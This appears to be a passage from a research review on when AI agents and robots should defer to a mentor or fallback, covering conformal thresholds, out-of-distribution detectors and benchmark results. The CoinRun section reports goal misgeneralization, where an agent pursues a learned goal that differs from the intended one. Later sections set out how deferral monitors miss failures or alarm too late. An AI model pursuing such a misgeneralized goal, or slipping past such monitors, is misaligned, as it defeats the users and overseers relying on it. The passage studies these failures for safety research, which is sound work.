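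Tomashevskiy's threshold depends on the horizon *T*, as the thresholds in the theory do. If the budget is measured in added probability of catastrophe, a budget of 0.01 keeps the total added risk to one percentage point for any *T*, and a budget that shrinks toward zero as *T* grows would make the total added risk vanish. But with a budget of 0.01 and a million steps, the starting threshold would be 0.00000001, and no realistic set of recordings could confirm that an estimate is accurate at that level. Dividing by *T* also made the break-even rule too strict earlier. Carrying unspent budget forward makes the threshold less strict, since actions that turn out to add no risk leave more budget for later ones.

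A conformal threshold does not depend on *T*, the number of decisions the robot will make. As engineers add recordings, it settles at a fixed quantile of the scores. At a 5% false-alarm rate per step, a robot whose scores kept the same distribution would defer needlessly about 50,000 times in a million steps, and the number would grow in proportion to *T*. An agent that stores a mentor's answers should defer less often as it learns, but a fixed threshold still leaves the possible harm from each mistake unchanged, and Plaut and colleagues need that harm to shrink as *T* grows.

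Engineers can still use α to plan the mentor's workload. If a surgeon can answer 10,000 questions in a million steps, α = 0.01 is a reasonable starting point, and 99 independent recorded scores are enough to set the threshold. Limiting missed catastrophes the same way is much harder, because the conformal rule requires at least 9,999 recorded examples of a known kind of failure to certify that the robot misses at most 1 in 10,000 of them. Engineers might be able to generate these examples in a simulator, but they should never collect them in a hospital.

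## How learned agents defer in experiments

The proofs assume that an agent can measure exactly how far a state is from the ones it remembers. An agent that plays a game from images has no such measure, so it needs a score computed from the image or from its neural network's activity. Experiments show that such a score can easily miss the one difference that matters.

### The agent that ignored the coin

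*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested deferral in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. The researchers trained an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent kept running to the right-hand wall and ignored the coin. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that coincides with the intended one only during training.

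The mentor was another PPO agent, trained on the new levels. In one group of five rules, the agent asked for help when it was unsure of its next action, for example when its most likely action had a low probability. The thresholds were percentiles of the values recorded on the training levels. In tests on 1,000 levels, all five rules improved on the agent's unaided performance, even when it rarely asked for help. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after its mistake, and hardly ever when it came across the coin.

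The ask rates suggest this happened because moving the coin hardly changed the overall distribution of scores. A threshold at the 20th percentile makes the agent ask at 20% of steps on the training levels, by construction, and it still asked at about 20% on the new levels. The ask rates for the other percentiles matched just as closely.

Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. It barely beat the action-based rules when it used the raw image, and did clearly better when it used the agent's internal representation. An agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, outperformed the action-based rules and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests often came early enough for the mentor to steer the agent towards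 the coin.

Two asking rules, trained with PPO directly on the new levels to see how much better a rule could do, both did far better than random asking and even better than the mentor playing alone. The rule given the image asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given only the agent's internal representation asked at 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. The likely explanation is that the representation does not include the coin, since the agent could earn full reward in training by running right.

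### Why no threshold can repair the score

If two states differ only in where the coin is and the agent represents them identically, any score computed from that representation is the same for both. Every threshold therefore makes the agent defer in both states or in neither.

If the score is unrelated to danger, deferring based on it is no better than asking for help at random, however the designer sets the threshold. It can be even worse than random if the score rises only after the mistake, as it did at the wall.

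Giving the detector the raw image restores the missing information, but Deep SVDD's weak result on raw images shows that this may not be enough. The coin covers few pixels, and nothing in an unsupervised detector's training makes it give them more weight than the background. Another option is to change how the agent is trained. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that in grid worlds, methods that choose training levels by the agent's regret led to goal misgeneralization less often than ordinary randomised training did. This leaves fewer mistakes for a detector to catch, though the methods did not always find the ideal policy.

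### Random asking in a larger benchmark

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot manipulation. At every step, the agent either acts or gives control to an expert. It has no access to the expert or the new tasks before the test. Each step of expert control subtracts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, so at α = 1 an agent that always defers earns a net reward of about zero. The benchmark averages performance over values of α because users differ in how much they value the expert's time.

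The agent's designers must choose a threshold without seeing the test. Danesh and colleagues simulate the test on the training tasks, with a partly trained copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. They try a range of thresholds and keep the one that earns the most reward. In most environments, knowing each threshold's true test performance would have helped little, although CoinRun was an exception.

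None of the 23 methods was best in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random with a tuned probability was among the strongest. Rules based on the agent's action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. But a neural network trained on the test tasks with the expert present did substantially better than the best practical method in 10 environments. Such networks did better in 15 environments when given the raw observation than when given only the agent's internal state. Danesh and colleagues conclude that thresholds on a single score are too simple. The comparison leaves out environments where the simulated test poorly matched the real one, and its experts were programs with a fixed penalty for asking them.

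A correctly set threshold can also become wrong once the agent starts deferring. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model hands difficult decisions to a larger one. The threshold is calibrated to produce a target number of handovers per episode, but the calibration runs used only the small model. Once the larger model takes some of the actions, the small model faces different situations and its uncertainty scores change. The paper suggests adjusting the threshold during a warm-up period with handovers switched on.

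### Whether the alarm comes in time

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) examined whether OOD detection makes a robot safer. They trained a simulated arm to carry a box to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 runs, and then changed the task in five ways. They counted a drop as dangerous if the box ended up on the floor or fell more than 10 cm onto the table.

The three detectors use different definitions of "unknown". One measures the distance between the current state and recorded states. Another measures how badly a network predicts the next several states from the sequence so far. The third, called PEDM, measures the error in predicting the next state from the current state and action. Each detector's threshold was the 99th percentile of its scores in normal runs.

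If every step of a changed run counts as unknown, the detectors look equally good, with an average AUROC (the chance that a step from a changed run scores higher than a normal step) of 0.89 or 0.90. Haider and colleagues then replayed each run that ended in a dangerous drop to find the last moment when freezing the arm would have prevented the drop. An alarm counted as successful only if it came before that moment. The table shows the results for PEDM, with 100 runs per change.

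| Change | Dangerous drops | Preventable by freezing | AUROC | Drops with a timely alarm | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as wide, deep and tall | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

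PEDM detected the moving box almost perfectly, but it raised an alarm in time for only 29% of the drops. This was largely due to the fallback. Freezing could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops, presumably because a moving box can slide off the table by itself.

The heavy box was harder to recognise because it looked normal until the arm lifted it. The detector based on distances between states gave a timely alarm for only 10% of these drops. But it did best, at 92%, for boxes near the table's edge, because their starting position was unusual. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) makes a similar distinction between states the agent rarely met in training and environments that respond differently to its actions. A designer who tests for only one of these may choose a detector that misses the other.

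If the false-alarm rate is the share of runs with an alarm but no dangerous drop, PEDM raised timely alarms for about 122 of 198 drops and false alarms in about 227 of the 302 runs without a drop. That is nearly two needless stops for every timely alarm.

### Detectors that find faults in normal runs

A high AUROC can also come from the way researchers run the test. Detector scores often drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong. If researchers introduce a fault partway through and compare later scores with earlier ones, this drift inflates the AUROC.

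*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) avoids the problem by pairing each faulty run with a normal run from the same random seed and comparing their scores at the same step. The paper cites an earlier test on a simulated lunar lander in which this correction lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, barely above chance. In the paper's own study of 15 detectors, eight appeared to detect a fault in runs that had none.

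The best detector in Mittag and colleagues' tests reached an AUROC of 0.958 across six environments. At a threshold that catches 95% of the steps after a fault begins, it flags 12.8% of normal steps. An agent that deferred at every flagged step would hand over about 128 times in a normal run of 1,000 steps. Averaging scores over the last 20 steps improved the AUROC by 0.04 at a middle level of fault severity, but it delays alarms. Haider and colleagues' arm needed 10 to 20 steps of warning on average, depending on the change, so averaging might use up much of the available time. Mittag and colleagues did not test a fallback, so their results do not show how many failures the alarms would prevent.

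Other recent systems try to predict failure instead of novelty. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines sequences of unusual observations with uncertainty about the robot's next actions, since unusual observations alone often don't lead to failure. But it measures unusualness in the policy's own internal representation, so it could share the CoinRun agent's blind spot.

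*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) measures the trade-off for a detector attached to a robot policy. The test used 2,772 recorded runs, of which 135 failed.

| Alarm threshold | Failing runs caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80% (108 runs) | 2.0% (about 53 runs) |
| 0.90 | 96% (about 130 runs) | 6.1% (about 161 runs) |

Lowering the threshold catches about 22 more failures and adds about 108 false alarms. That is a good tradeoff if an alarm only makes the robot back up and try again, but a bad one if it calls a surgeon away from another patient.

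### When the fallback is worse than the agent

Let *A*(*s*) be the chance of failure if the agent carries on in state *s*, and *F*(*s*) the chance if the fallback takes over. Deferring changes the risk by *F*(*s*) − *A*(*s*), so it helps only if the fallback is less likely to fail in the states where the agent defers, regardless of its average performance elsewhere. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in businesses, makes the related point that a deferral rate doesn't measure what happens to the deferred cases.

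In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) show how much harm a weak fallback can do. Their agent learns to walk in simulation, and a separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot's height and tilt are too far from an upright pose. In one experiment on a two-legged walker, they kept this trigger fixed and changed only the controller. They had first measured each controller's catch rate, the share of falls it prevented when tested on 200 states in which the robot was about to fall. The table gives averages over ten training runs of 8 million steps each.

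| Recovery controller | Catch rate | Falls in training | Steps per fall | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37,954 | 211 | 848 |
| Strongest | 97% | 9,634 | 830 | 636 |
| Middle | 72% | 120,080 | 67 | 29 |
| Weakest | 58% | 115,608 | 69 | 30 |

The strongest controller reduced falls by a factor of nearly four, while the other two roughly tripled them and almost completely prevented the agent from learning to walk.

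A 72% catch rate is an improvement over leaving the robot uncontrolled, which led to a fall from 88% to 97% of the test states. The improvement over the learning agent may be smaller, because the agent might have recovered from many of those states itself. The risk of a fall also accumulates over repeated handovers. If every handover succeeded independently at the tested rate, the robot would fall on average once in about 33 handovers with the strongest controller and once in 3.6 with the middle one.

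With the strongest controller, the trigger radius determined how often the agent deferred. Like the familiarity threshold ε, a smaller radius means more deferral.

| Trigger radius | Steps under recovery, late in training | Falls | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27% | 9,634 | 636 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 17,722 | 333 |
| 0.8 | 10.5% | 29,984 | 283 |

More deferral led to fewer falls and higher reward here, but the agent came to depend on it. After training at the smallest radius, the agent's reward dropped from 636 to 260 when recovery was switched off.

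These runs used a distance that Daneshmand and colleagues had rescaled to reach about 1 just as the robot fell, whether it tipped over or sank. Their original distance never went much above 0.55 when the robot sank straight down, while the trigger radius grew past that value during training. With the original distance, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the trigger never fired, so the fallback had no chance to prevent them, and even the strongest controller left at least 33,000 falls.

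Safety also depends on what the agent learns from the fallback. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the recovery controller succeeded in only 70% to 91% of tests. Two other methods that relied on it had about 52,000 and 55,000 falls, compared with 37,600 for an agent without recovery. SafeExplorer had 866, mainly because its agent imitates the controller's actions only when a recovery succeeds. But training the controller caused another 17,723 falls. Including them, SafeExplorer reduced falls by a factor of about two, rather than 43, compared with the agent without recovery. All of these falls happened in a simulator that could reset the robot, and even 866 would be far too many for a task in which one fall is fatal.

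A specialised fallback may need its own familiarity test, because it too can face conditions it wasn't trained for. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) describes controllers trained for a simulated robot whose torso was three or five times heavier than normal. When the torso was only twice as heavy, the system used these specialists 70% of the time, and average reward fell from 40.1 to 35.9, though this difference was well within the variation in the results. When friction or damping changed instead, a check that could reject the specialists kept the ordinary policy in control about 99% of the time, and reward barely changed.

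### Language models that decide when to ask

Some language-model agents have no explicit threshold and decide for themselves whether to ask a person. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested several models that had to explain a robot's failure and could either act on their own judgement or ask a question for a stated penalty. Given the models' accuracy, the best policy was to ask only when the penalty was below about 5.3.

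None of the models adjusted how often it asked to the penalty for asking. Pixtral asked every time, while Llama asked in only 19% to 29% of cases. The rate for one version of Cosmos ranged from 11% to 89% depending on how the researchers worded the instructions. The four models with the relevant data reached accuracies of 70% to 81% after one question, but without help none of them beat always giving the most common answer. With a penalty of 1 per question, Llama scored up to about 5 points per episode below the best policy because it asked too rarely. A designer who knows the penalty for a question would do better to set an explicit threshold than to describe the penalty in a prompt.

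An explicit threshold can work well when the score is informative. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with a confidence threshold of 0.5 made 69% of decisions itself, and only one of those 251 was invalid. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced that share to 44%. No unsafe decision occurred at any threshold, so stricter thresholds had little room to improve safety in this test. This is weak evidence about rare disasters, because observing none in 251 independent decisions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. Unlike the CoinRun scores, this confidence score clearly beat random deferral at the same level of autonomy.

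Even a well-timed question helps only if the agent uses the answer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents software and database tasks with missing information that a person can supply. Claude Opus 4.6, a model since superseded, asked an average of 4.7 questions per software task and 4.5 per database task. Its questions uncovered 35% of the missing information in software tasks and 61% in database tasks. Within three attempts, it solved 9% of the software tasks and 39% of the database tasks. GPT 5.3 Codex asked only 1.5 questions per software task and 1.0 per database task. *HiL-Bench* notes that models that asked more questions did not necessarily make better use of the answers.
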